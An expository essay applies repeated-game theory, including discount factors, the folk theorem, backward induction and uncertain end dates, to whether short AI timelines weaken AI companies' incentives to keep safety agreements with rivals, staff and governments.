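# Known and uncertain endpoints: how short AI timelines affect restraint

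## How expected future dealings restrain people now

People and firms often keep agreements they could gain by breaking, because they would lose future dealings with those they let down. Game theorists use the term "shadow of the future" for this effect of expected future dealings on present conduct. The head of a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may have several such agreements, such as promises to rival companies to hold back a dangerous system, to a government to report test results honestly, and to staff about how the company will use its models. Breaking any of them might bring an immediate gain. At the extreme, the same person might use the company's systems to try to seize power over a state.

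The leading AI developer has a reason to keep its promises: if it broke them, staff could resign, investors could withdraw, regulators could step in and rivals could drop their own promises. But these consequences would take time, and transformative AI might arrive first. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power at least as deeply as the industrial revolution did. If its arrival ended the dealings through which others could penalize the developer, it is unclear how much of the restraint would remain.

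Restraint here means keeping to an agreement, rule or norm when breaking it would bring an immediate gain. People show restraint for reasons besides the fear of losing future dealings. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017), a review of research on cooperation, reports that people behave generously even in anonymous, one-time encounters with real money at stake. An end to future dealings threatens only the part of restraint that depends on later reward and punishment, and game theorists can calculate fairly exactly how large that part is in simple cases.

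### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, named for a story about two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, then at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

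Suppose two AI companies have agreed to test every new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A company cooperates if it runs the tests and defects if it secretly skips them. The table shows one company's payoff for each pair of choices, and the same table applies to the other company.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

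A company that skips the tests (defects) while its rival runs them (cooperates) reaches the market first and gets 5, the temptation payoff (T), while the rival gets 0, the sucker's payoff (S). If both cooperate, each gets 3, the reward (R), and if both defect, each gets 1, the punishment (P). Each company therefore does better by defecting whatever its rival does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. Two companies that reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

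The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these four numbers in 1984, and they have become customary. They need not represent money or even self-interest. A company head who cares only about humanity, and believes it will fare best if their company wins, can face the same payoffs.

### Repetition and the discount factor

The situation changes if the companies expect further rounds, where a round is an occasion on which both choose. Each company can then make its later cooperation depend on what the other has done so far. The harshest way to do this is grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting in every later round. John Nash described it in written comments on a draft of Flood's report. He noted that in a game of indefinite length, two players who both follow grim trigger are in equilibrium, which means that neither gains by being the only one to switch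 strategies.

Whether that holds depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away is weighted by δ², one three rounds away by δ³, and so on.

Take a company whose rival follows grim trigger. If it keeps the agreement in every round, it gets 3 each time, which is worth

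3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If it breaks the agreement now, it gets 5 once. The rival then defects for ever, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, for 1 in each later round. The total is

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 5δ + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and hence

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

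A company will keep the agreement only if its discount factor, the value it places on the next round relative to the present one, is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Here T is the company's payoff from breaking the agreement while the other company keeps it, R is its payoff when both keep it, and P is its payoff when both break it. If this threshold is one half, a company that values the next round at less than half as much as the present one will break the agreement.

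| Discount factor | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

No strategy can sustain steady mutual cooperation below 0.5. A company can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so a rival cannot threaten a worse punishment than the one in grim trigger. That threat is also believable, because once both companies are defecting, a company that returned to cooperation alone would get 0 instead of 1.

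### The condition as a number of rounds

People may give later rounds less weight because they are impatient or because they doubt those rounds will happen. Doubt is the more important reason for questions about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes little mathematical difference which of the two the discount factor δ represents.

Consider, then, a company with no ordinary discounting at all. It cares as much about a payoff in ten rounds' time as about one today, but it is unsure how many rounds there will be. Breaking the agreement gains it 5 − 3 = 2 now. It loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round that actually takes place. If N is the expected number of later rounds, the expected loss is 2N, and keeping the agreement pays when

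N ≥ (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1.

The company must expect, on average, at least one more round. This agrees with the earlier result, because if every round has an even chance of leading to another, the expected number of later rounds is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.

The expected number of future rounds must be at least 1 in every round the players might reach, because the argument assumes they would still be cooperating then. If both players foresee which round is the last, the number in that round is 0, so cooperation fails there. Backward induction, which means working out rational play in the last round first and then in each earlier one, shows that cooperation then fails in every earlier round too.

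With these payoffs, the threshold of one further round is easy to meet. A company that cuts its estimate of the remaining rounds from ten to three still has good reason to keep its word, but a cut from 1.5 to 0.5 removes that reason. The threshold depends on the payoffs, because N must be at least (T − R)/(R − P). If the temptation payoff were 23 instead of 5, the company would need to expect ten further rounds.

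The threshold also depends on how sure the company is that its rival will cooperate. The calculation so far assumes that the rival will cooperate for as long as the company does. Perc and colleagues report the threshold for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to always defect or to play tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. For this player to cooperate, the chance of another round must be at least (T + P − S − R)/(T − S). With the payoffs here, that is 0.6, or 1.5 expected later rounds.

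How long a round lasts in calendar time depends on how quickly the other side can find out and react. Suppose payoffs accrue steadily and rivals need six months to discover that a company has dropped its tests. The company gains the extra 2 for six months, then loses 2 for as long as the dealings continue. For restraint to be the better choice, the company must expect the dealings to continue for about six months after the discovery. If discovery took two years, it would have to expect them to continue for another two years.

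### The folk theorem and its assumptions

Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is a special case of a wider result, the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version of it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Roughly, sufficiently patient players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that worst payoff is 1 per round, so steady cooperation at 3 qualifies, as do many arrangements in which one side does better than the other.

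The threshold of 0.5 expresses the theorem's assumption that players are patient. The theorem also requires that players can observe each other's actions. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the theorem to competition between states over AI, and stress that punishment can work only if a country can tell when its rival has stopped cooperating. With the payoffs above, if a breach has only an even chance of being detected, the expected loss from it halves, and the company must expect two later rounds instead of one for restraint to be worthwhile.

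Finally, the players must be able and willing to punish. They may be unwilling because punishing often hurts the punisher too. Fudenberg and Maskin deal with this in the two-player case by having both sides inflict the harshest penalty on each other for a limited number of rounds after a breach and then return to cooperation. If either player shirks the punishment, it starts again. With three or more players, their proof needs a further condition that lets the group reward those who carried out the punishment.

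The other party's ability to retaliate matters at least as much. Perc and colleagues describe two simple experiments. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger, who must accept the split, and the most common offer is nothing. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse, in which case neither gets anything, and the most common offer is half. The games suggest how much decent treatment can depend on the other party's power to retaliate, though they don't test the effect of expected future dealings, because the players have none.

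The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain cooperation, but not that they will. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, and the theorem does not predict which equilibrium they will reach. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory work by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), quotes the economist Jean Tirole's complaint that having so many equilibria is "an embarrassment of riches". The survey also finds that most people do not cooperate merely because the theoretical condition holds. Cooperation rates are high only where cooperating is a good bet even for someone quite unsure of what the other player will do. The threshold of one expected round is therefore best read as a minimum, since future dealings are too weak a motive to hold an agreement together below it and may still fail to do so above it.

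### What holds AI leaders back, and why it might stop

In *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992), Axelrod recalled that his interest in game theory began with international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war. He concluded that reciprocity can sustain cooperation among self-interested actors without a central authority, provided that future dealings matter enough to them.

The head of an AI company deals with many parties besides rival companies. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) surveys models with many players and emphasises that how far people can cooperate depends on what they can learn about each other and which rewards and punishments are feasible. AI leaders are fairly exposed on both counts, because they work in public view and several groups hold something they need. An article from Brookings, the Washington research institute, argues that the sought-after people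 who build AI systems could organise, as technology workers at Amazon and Google occasionally have, and insist on a say in how companies evaluate models and direct research. The article adds that employees have barely begun to use this power, so the sanction is largely untested.

Investors and boards can restrain a company's leader more directly. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers what would happen if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to shut the company down. It predicts that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him. The authors would welcome a shutdown, so their example is a problem for anyone who relies on such pressure for safety. Leaders who depend on others have reason to do what those people want, which may not be what the public would want.

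All these sanctions work because the leader still needs something other people can withhold. Transformative AI might change that. A company whose systems could do its employees' work would lose little if the employees walked out. With a large enough economic or military advantage, whoever controlled the systems might no longer need investors or trading partners, and might have little to fear from courts or foreign governments. Abraham and colleagues build this into their model by treating the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks, as a one-time event that ends the game. The first to develop it could plausibly gain military advantage, geopolitical leverage and influence over technical standards.

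An attempt to seize power with AI differs from an ordinary broken promise because, if it succeeded, it would itself end the dealings in which it could be punished. This would be true however many further rounds everyone had expected the day before. A company that skips its promised tests, by contrast, hopes that the dealings will end before the penalty arrives.

The assumption that transformative AI would end the relevant dealings is demanding. It requires that one party firmly control the technology, that this party's lead last long enough to matter, and that the others lose their means of retaliation. Several companies might instead develop it within months of one another, or the leader might still need chips and electricity that others supply. Abraham and colleagues allow that laggards could benefit from the first mover's efforts, which would change the game. If dealings continue after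 transformative AI arrives, with far more wealth at stake, a reputation for keeping promises could be worth more than it is now.

People's beliefs about the date matter as well as their beliefs about the event. An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. A short timeline puts much of the probability on the next few years. Two company heads may both think 2030 is the most likely year, but one may be almost certain of it while the other considers every year from 2027 to 2050 a real possibility. Only the first is close to having a known endpoint, and only if the other players also know the date and know that everyone else knows it. The second faces an uncertain endpoint, which the players can describe only with probabilities.

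## A known last round, and what changes when knowledge of it is imperfect

Suppose the two AI companies know they will face each other exactly five times. As before, each company gets 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Neither company discounts later rounds, so each wants the largest total for itself over the five.

Backward induction starts with round five. A rival has no later round in which to respond, so each company does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both get 1. In round four, each company can foresee that its rival will defect in round five regardless, so keeping the agreement now cannot secure cooperation later. Round five adds the same 1 to every round-four payoff, which does not change which choice is better, so both companies defect again. The same reasoning applies to round three, with 2 added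 to each payoff, and so on back to round one.

| Round | Certain payoff from later rounds | Cooperate or defect, if the rival cooperates | Cooperate or defect, if the rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 or 5 | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 or 6 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 or 7 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 or 8 | 3 or 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 or 9 | 4 or 5 |

The companies end with 5 each, but they would have had 15 each if they had cooperated throughout. A longer game only increases the amount they forgo. Over a hundred rounds, they would get 100 each instead of 300.

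Grim trigger fails when the last round is known because it threatens permanent defection, which the rival expects even if it complies. A threat can restrain a company only if carrying it out would leave the company worse off than if it had complied.

### The premises of the argument

Defection spreads back from the last round to the first only if it is common knowledge between the two companies which round is last and that both are rational. The one-round game must also have only one equilibrium.

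A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that she alone knows. If one of them mentions it aloud to the others, it becomes common knowledge among them.

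In the five-round game, a company needs one more of these layers for each step back from the last round. To defect in round five, it need only be rational and know that the round is the last. To be sure that defection is right in round four, it must also know that its rival is rational and knows which round is last. In round three, it must also know that its rival knows the same about it. To be sure that defection is right from the first round, a company needs four layers in a five-round game and ninety-nine in a hundred-round game. A company that can be sure of only three layers has a firm reason to defect in the last four rounds, but not before.

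Doubt about whether the other player is rational can have a similar effect to doubt about when the game will end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues proved in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that if one player sees even a small chance that the other is committed to tit for tat, the players can cooperate until the last few rounds of a long game.

The argument also assumes that players can treat the last round differently from the rest. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) drops this assumption. Its solution concept has each player follow grim trigger with the same probability at every point in the game, so a player cannot plan to cooperate four times and defect once. Following grim trigger without fail is then an equilibrium in a game of H rounds if

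(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

With the payoffs here, H must be at least 3, so cooperation survives all five rounds. The formula is close to the earlier requirement that a company expect at least one further round. A company that occasionally departs from its strategy is equally likely to do so in any round, and in a five-round game an average of two rounds remain after a departure. The new condition only requires enough rounds to remain on average, while backward induction requires enough to remain after every round, including the last. The new condition may describe a company that makes honesty a settled policy and rarely reconsiders it, but it does not describe an executive who is waiting for the right moment to break a promise.

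### A second equilibrium in the last round

Even with a known date and full common knowledge, cooperation can survive until shortly before the end if the last round could go well or badly for the players. *Repeated Games*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, uses an example from the economist Robert Gibbons in which two players meet twice and have three actions. For the AI companies, the third action might be to join a shared testing body, which is useless unless both join. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the company that chooses the row.

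| | Defect | Cooperate | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Join | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the companies met only once, they would not cooperate, because either could get 5 instead of 4 by defecting. But the one-round game has two equilibria in which each company chooses a definite action: both defect, or both join. Suppose the game has two rounds, and the companies plan to cooperate in the first, then join in the second if both cooperated and defect otherwise. A company that keeps to the plan gets 4 + 3 = 7. One that defects in round one gets 5 + 1 = 6. So both cooperate in round one, even though they know the next round is the last.

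The threat is believable because neither company would gain by abandoning it alone. If both are going to defect in round two, a company that tried to join alone would get 0. Cooperation remains impossible in the last round, since nothing comes after it.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under fairly weak conditions, players in a long enough game can come as close as they like to any average payoff that the folk theorem allows in endless games. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, explains the proof. Far from the end, players punish a breach as they would in an endless game. Near the end, they enter a closing phase of fixed length and play equilibria that are good for everyone if all has gone well, or the offender's worst equilibrium if it has not. Because the length of this phase is fixed, its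 effect on the average payoff shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

Benoit and Krishna required every player to have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game. Smith found that a weaker condition is enough. In one of Smith's examples, the one-round equilibria always give the first two players 2, but give the third either 2 or 3. Only the third player's payoff depends on which equilibrium is played last, so at first only that player can be threatened. But the threat of the worse equilibrium can induce the third player to help punish the second, and the two of them can then punish the first. The second player's payoff starts to depend on conduct only in games of at least five rounds, and the first player's only in games of at least nineteen.

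Smith shows that if no such chain reaches a player, that player gets the one-round equilibrium payoff in every round, however long the game is. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma, because its only equilibrium gives each side a payoff of 1.

Whether the race to build AI resembles the prisoner's dilemma in this respect depends on what follows the last round. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, suggest viewing any repeated game as a finite series of rounds followed by an "end-game" of unspecified form. The answer then depends on whether the end-game has several equilibria far enough apart to serve as reward and punishment. If the companies or states approaching transformative AI expect to settle its terms afterwards, and could do so generously or grudgingly, their earlier conduct might determine which. But if the winner could impose its terms on everyone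 else, the losers would have nothing left to threaten it with.

The threat in Gibbons's example is also hard to rely on in practice. Carrying it out lowers both companies' payoffs by 2, so after a breach both would prefer to forget it and join the shared body after all. A company that expected this forgiveness would defect in round one. The theorem assumes that the companies are bound by what they expect of each other and cannot make a new agreement.

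### Nearly knowing the date

The assumption of common knowledge is more fragile than the assumption of a single equilibrium. Two companies may both believe that the race will end in 2029 without either being sure what the other believes. Their situation differs from one in which both are equally unsure of the date. Neyman and Sorin (2010), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, call uncertainty about a game's length "public" when it is the same for all players. Private information about the length has different effects, because each player must then guess what the others know.

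Samuelson (1987), in *A Note on Uncertainty and Cooperation in a Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that mutual cooperation can occur in equilibrium when each player has some private information about the number of rounds. Earlier explanations of why well-informed, rational players might cooperate in a finite game had assumed that they did not know how many rounds there would be. Samuelson thought this assumption uncomfortably strong in many cases.

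How little uncertainty is enough? Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, gave a striking answer. Neyman's players satisfy three conditions:

- They are never wrong about the number of rounds by more than a fixed margin.
- They almost always know the number exactly. They also know that the others know it, and that the others know that they know, through a number of layers equal to a small fraction of the length of the game.
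- The number of rounds is random, but its departure from its average is exponentially small.

Despite knowing so much, the players can cooperate, and can approximate any outcome the folk theorem allows, using threats they would be willing to carry out. In an earlier discussion paper on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Neyman showed that a margin of error of one round was enough, though he did not require the threats to be believable.

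Neyman's second condition leaves room for cooperation. In a game of 1,000 rounds, if the small fraction is 1 percent, the players have ten layers of knowledge about each other's knowledge. Backward induction needs 999 layers to reach the first round, so ten layers give the players a firm reason to defect only in about the last eleven rounds.

A quantity is exponentially small in the length of the game if each extra round multiplies it by some fixed fraction. If the fraction were one half, the departure from certainty would be about one in a million in a game of 20 rounds and about one in a trillion in a game of 40. The model in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) differs from Neyman's, but its arithmetic is easy to follow and helps explain how such a small doubt could influence anyone.

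In this model a single event ends the game for both players, as when two colleagues' employer goes bankrupt. Each player has some chance, say 99 percent, of learning the date in advance, and otherwise knows only that any round may be the last. Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. Players who don't know the date cooperate until someone defects, if the game is unlikely enough to end in any given round. Players who know the date want to defect just before the other does, but they can't be sure that the other knows it too, and a player who doesn't would keep cooperating to the end.

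In Salmi's equilibrium, players who know the date always cooperate until a certain number of rounds before the end. After that they choose at random in each round, with odds that leave the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating now lowers a player's payoff by 1, and raises it by 3 in the next round only if the other player cooperates in both rounds. A player is therefore willing to randomise only if the chance of this is exactly one in three. This means that the chance that the other player has cooperated throughout falls to a third of its value every two rounds. It cannot fall below 1 percent, the chance that the other player does not know the date and will never defect first. Starting from 100 percent, it can be divided by three four times, over eight rounds, and stay above 1 percent. Defection can therefore begin at most eight rounds before the last one.

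If the chance that a player does not know the date were one in a million, the same calculation would give 24 rounds of defection. Dividing that chance by three makes defection start only two rounds earlier. For defection to start in the first round of a 100-round game, the chance would have to be below about one in 10²³.

These results show only what well-informed players could do, since permanent defection remains an equilibrium in all of these models. The players must also calculate very precise probabilities and trust each other to do the same, and few executives work this way. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007), in *Time to Defect*, tested whether people cooperate when they receive different signals about the length of a game. The theory does establish that a widely shared belief in an approaching end does not by itself make early defection the only rational course.

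Backward induction is also sensitive to detail in games with more players. In *Backward Induction is not Robust*, Kilgour and Brams find that the outcome of a three-person duel can depend on whether the number of rounds is odd or even and on whether the players know which round is last.

### Private dates that may coincide

An AI race may end at different times for different companies. One company may stop needing its rival's goodwill while the rival still needs its own. Salmi's main model fits this situation better than a model with a common shock does. Each player privately learns their own exit time, and the game ends when the first player leaves. Each player therefore knows the latest date the game can end, but not whether the other will leave earlier.

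When the two exit times are independent, a player always defects in the last round before leaving. In the round before that, the player reasons that the other probably intends to stay longer and so expects cooperation to continue. If the player cooperates once more, they can count on the other to cooperate in the last round and can exploit that. Defection does not spread to earlier rounds because the other player does not know that the end is so near.

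If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, this works as long as the chance of a further round is at least one third. Salmi finds that the threshold is the same when neither player knows anything about the exit times. With private knowledge of the end, the pair loses only the last round of cooperation. The thresholds are equal because defecting gains a player the same amount in this model whatever the other player does. With payoffs like those of the two AI companies, where defecting gains more against a cooperative rival, the threshold would be somewhat lower with private knowledge than without it.

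However, exit times may well be related. Salmi's examples include small law firms that dissolve after a contract with a big client ends, and couples who face a higher risk of divorce after their youngest child moves out. Leading AI companies buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so a company that sees its own breakthrough coming might reasonably suspect that its rival does too.

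To represent this, Salmi supposes that the two exit times are identical with probability α and independent otherwise. If α is high, a player with two rounds left expects the other to defect in the last round regardless, and the simple strategy of cooperating until someone defects or one's own last round arrives no longer works. With a cost c and a benefit b, it can be an equilibrium only if

α < (b − c)/(b + c).

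For a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the limit is 0.5. At this limit, a player in the second-to-last round before leaving estimates about a one-third chance that the other will stay longer, which is just enough to justify giving up 1 for a chance to gain 3.

Above the limit, the players can still cooperate by randomising near the end, much as they do when a common event ends the game. Salmi proves that for any α below 1, average payoffs approach those of full cooperation as exits become rarer. This holds even if the players are 99.9 percent sure that they will leave together, provided the game is long enough that the randomised last phase has little effect on average payoffs.

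Both conditions could fail for AI. The result is about long relationships, and a race with three or four rounds left may consist only of the last phase. Salmi also finds that cooperation might collapse early if the players' exit times become more closely aligned as the game goes on, or if the players learn each other's exit times by waiting. The randomising phase would then have to grow longer as the end approached. AI developers might be in this position if evidence of an imminent breakthrough became steadily harder for anyone to miss.

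Salmi concludes that an employer about to break up a team may do less damage to cooperation by telling each member privately than by announcing it publicly, even if each member can guess fairly well what the others have heard. If the same holds for AI, a date announced jointly by governments or companies could weaken restraint more than the same date held privately by each of them. But openness about progress also makes breaches easier to detect, so it could strengthen or weaken restraint overall.

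### An end that only one side sees coming

If both sides know which round is the last, and each knows that the other knows, neither trusts the other and neither is surprised. If only one side knows, the agreement can hold until the last round, when that side breaks it while the other still complies.

Suppose that the two AI companies will play ten rounds with the original payoffs. If the number of rounds is common knowledge, both defect throughout and get 10 each. Suppose instead that only company A knows the number, while company B thinks the game is likely to last and follows grim trigger. A has no reason to defect early, because defecting in round nine would give it 5 and then 1, while waiting until round ten gives it 3 and then 5. A therefore cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, for a total of 32, while B gets 27. Both do better than they would have with common knowledge,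 even though A deceived B.

The conclusion changes if the last breach is much more harmful than the others, as seizing power with advanced AI presumably would be. If B lost more than 17 from being betrayed in round ten, it would do worse than the 10 it gets when both know the date. B might also foresee the danger without knowing when it will come. Suppose B would lose 100 from the final betrayal and thinks each round has a 5 percent chance of being the last. Cooperating would then give B an average of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2.15 per round, which is worse than the 1 it gets when both defect, so B would have reason to abandon the agreement at once. If the chance were 1 percent, the average would be 1.97, and cooperation could be worthwhile.

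When only the insider knows when the end will come, restraint can fail in two ways. The insider can betray an outsider who is confident that the end is distant and so suspects nothing. But if the outsider is worried enough that the end is near, restraint breaks down even though the insider would have been happy to continue for years.

Salmi also studies a version in which one player certainly knows when the game will end and the other knows only with some probability. The players can again cooperate for most of a long game. If the second player does know when the game will end, that player randomises near the end in a way that makes ignorance look more likely, so that the first player keeps cooperating. A player can therefore benefit from appearing unaware that the end is near.

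Heller's *Three Steps Ahead* (2014) lets players choose how early they will learn the length of the game. A player with a foresight of three, for example, learns it three rounds before the end. The game is long, and its length is random. Each player also has a probability p of discovering the other's foresight. Successful types become more common over time, as they would if people copied those who did well.

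Heller finds a stable population in which some players look one step ahead and the rest look three. The most far-sighted players don't take over, even though they can defect just before everyone else. The short-sighted players defect only in the last round. The far-sighted players defect in the last two rounds, and also in the third-to-last if they have discovered that their opponent sees as far as they do. If they discover that the opponent is short-sighted, they cooperate in that round, because they know the opponent will keep cooperating. Short sight thus works as a kind of commitment. A short-sighted player does worse in the second-to-last round, but gets an extra round of cooperation from opponents who notice the short sight.

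The balance depends on the payoffs. Suppose each player gets 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0, and foresight carries no penalty. If the probability p that players discover each other's foresight is one half, the stable population is half short-sighted and half far-sighted. A similar balance exists for p between about 0.31 and 0.8. If p is much lower, short-sighted players score too little to survive, because opponents seldom notice their short sight. If p is much higher, players enter an arms race towards longer foresight and earlier defection. Heller also shows that a population that always defects is stable, though a small group of cooperators can invade it more easily as the expected length of the game grows.

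Heller notes that the model can also describe people who deliberately decide how much effort to spend spotting early signs that a relationship is about to end. AI companies make such decisions when they track their rivals' progress and forecast their own, and their insiders may see advances before outsiders do. A company that watched closely for the end of its dealings with a rival might gain an advantage by defecting one round before the rival, but if the rival noticed, it would also have reason to defect earlier.

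## A constant chance of ending and the effective discount factor

Suppose instead that neither AI company knows which round will be the last. After each round, transformative AI arrives with probability h and ends the interaction. Otherwise, they play another round. This probability is called the hazard, the chance that the interaction ends after the current round, given that it has lasted this long. In the simplest case the hazard is constant, so the interaction is as likely to end after the hundredth round, if it gets that far, as after the first.

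Let β be the ordinary discount factor, which now represents impatience alone. The next round takes place with probability 1 − h, so a payoff of 3 in that round is worth 3β(1 − h) today. For a payoff two rounds away the game must survive twice, which gives a weight of β²(1 − h)². If both companies follow grim trigger, keeping the agreement is worth

3 + 3β(1 − h) + 3β²(1 − h)² + … = 3/(1 − β(1 − h)).

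This is the sum for an endless game, with the effective discount factor β(1 − h) in place of δ. If β is 0.98 and the hazard h is 10 percent, the effective discount factor is 0.882, and the companies have the same reasons to cooperate as in an endless game with a discount factor of 0.882. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, restraint is possible if β(1 − h) is at least 0.5.

*Payment schemes in random-termination experimental games* explains that impatience and doubt about the next round are interchangeable in this way only if players care about average payoffs and not about risk. For a perfectly patient company facing a hazard of one half, keeping the agreement and breaking it are both worth 6 on average. But half the time the game ends after one round, and the company gets 3 if it kept the agreement and 5 if it broke it. Keeping the agreement yields more only if the game lasts at least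 three rounds. A cautious company would therefore break the agreement at a hazard where the formula makes it indifferent.

Laboratory subjects do not treat a random end and shrinking payoffs as equivalent either. In *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory*, Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared four ways of producing the same discount rate, some of which combined shrinking payoffs with a random end. Subjects defected more under the methods that led them to expect longer interactions.

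### Why defection has no last round to spread from

Backward induction requires a round that the players know is the last. Here the companies know that their dealings will end eventually, but after every round there is a 1 − h chance of another. The expected number of further rounds is (1 − h)/h, and it does not fall as the game goes on. With a hazard of 10 percent, the companies expect nine more rounds after the first, and if they reach the fiftieth, they expect nine more after that, so a threat strong enough to restrain them in the first round is just as strong in the fiftieth.

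The game must have no maximum number of rounds. If everyone knew that it could not go beyond round 1,000, however unlikely it was to get that far, the hazard in that round would be 1. Both companies would defect in that round, and backward induction could then apply to every earlier round.

### From timelines to hazards

A timeline with a constant hazard has a simple relation to its median, the date by which there is an even chance that transformative AI has arrived. If the median is M months away, the dealings have an even chance of surviving M months, so

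(1 − h)^M = 0.5, and h = 1 − 0.5^(1/M).

The table gives the results for monthly rounds and perfectly patient companies.

| Median arrival | Monthly hazard | Effective discount factor | Expected further months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.3% | 0.997 | 346 |
| 5 years | 1.1% | 0.989 | 86 |
| 2 years | 2.8% | 0.972 | 34 |
| 1 year | 5.6% | 0.944 | 17 |

Even with a one-year median, the effective discount factor is about 0.94, well above the threshold of 0.5. Keeping the agreement is worth about 53 and breaking it about 22. Ordinary impatience makes little difference, since a company that valued next year's payoffs 10 percent less than this year's would still have a factor of about 0.94. The factor would fall to 0.5 only if the companies thought there was an even chance of the end coming within a month. Short timelines alone therefore don't make it worthwhile to break the agreement in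 this game. A company head who used to expect transformative AI in twenty years and now expects it in one faces a hazard nearly twenty times higher, but still has good reason to keep the agreement.

A constant hazard is an odd way to forecast transformative AI. With a five-year median, it implies a 13 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in the first year and a 25 percent chance that it still hasn't arrived after ten. It also implies that if five years pass without transformative AI, the median will still be five years away. Many people expect the yearly chance to grow as the technology improves, and a changing hazard needs a separate calculation.

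The choice of a month as the length of a round matters more. With yearly rounds, a one-year median gives a hazard of one half and an effective discount factor of exactly 0.5, so restraint would be barely sustainable. The two cases differ only in the rival's speed of response, not in the technology or anyone's forecast. The monthly figures assume that the rival notices a breach and reacts within a month.

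### When a breach takes time to discover

Keep the monthly rounds, but suppose that a rival discovers a breach only after L of them. A company that secretly skips its safety tests then gets 5 in each of L months while its rival goes on complying. After that both defect, and it gets 1 a month. Writing δ for the effective discount factor, the breach is worth

5(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) + δ^L + δ^(L+1) + … = (5 − 4δ^L)/(1 − δ).

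Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ), so it is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, which means

δ^L ≥ 0.5.

With other payoffs, the right-hand side is again (T − R)/(T − P). If the companies are perfectly patient, δ^L is the chance that their dealings will last long enough for the punishment to begin.

For a lag of twelve months, δ^L is 0.97 with a 20-year median, 0.87 with a 5-year median, 0.71 with a 2-year median and 0.50 with a 1-year median. With the 1-year median, the condition only just holds, because the lag equals the median. The company's dealings then last 17.8 months on average, counting the present one. Of these, 8.9 fall in the first year, when it would gain an extra 2 a month from cheating, and 8.9 fall later, when it would lose 2 a month, so the expected gain and loss are equal. If the company also discounts later payoffs at all, it does better to cheat. Discounting next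 year's payoffs by 10 percent, for example, lowers δ^L to 0.45.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition for agreements between states, using continuous time instead of rounds. In the notation used here, the detection lag multiplied by the discount rate must not exceed the natural logarithm of (T − P)/(T − R). Doubling the lag therefore has the same effect on restraint as doubling the discount rate.

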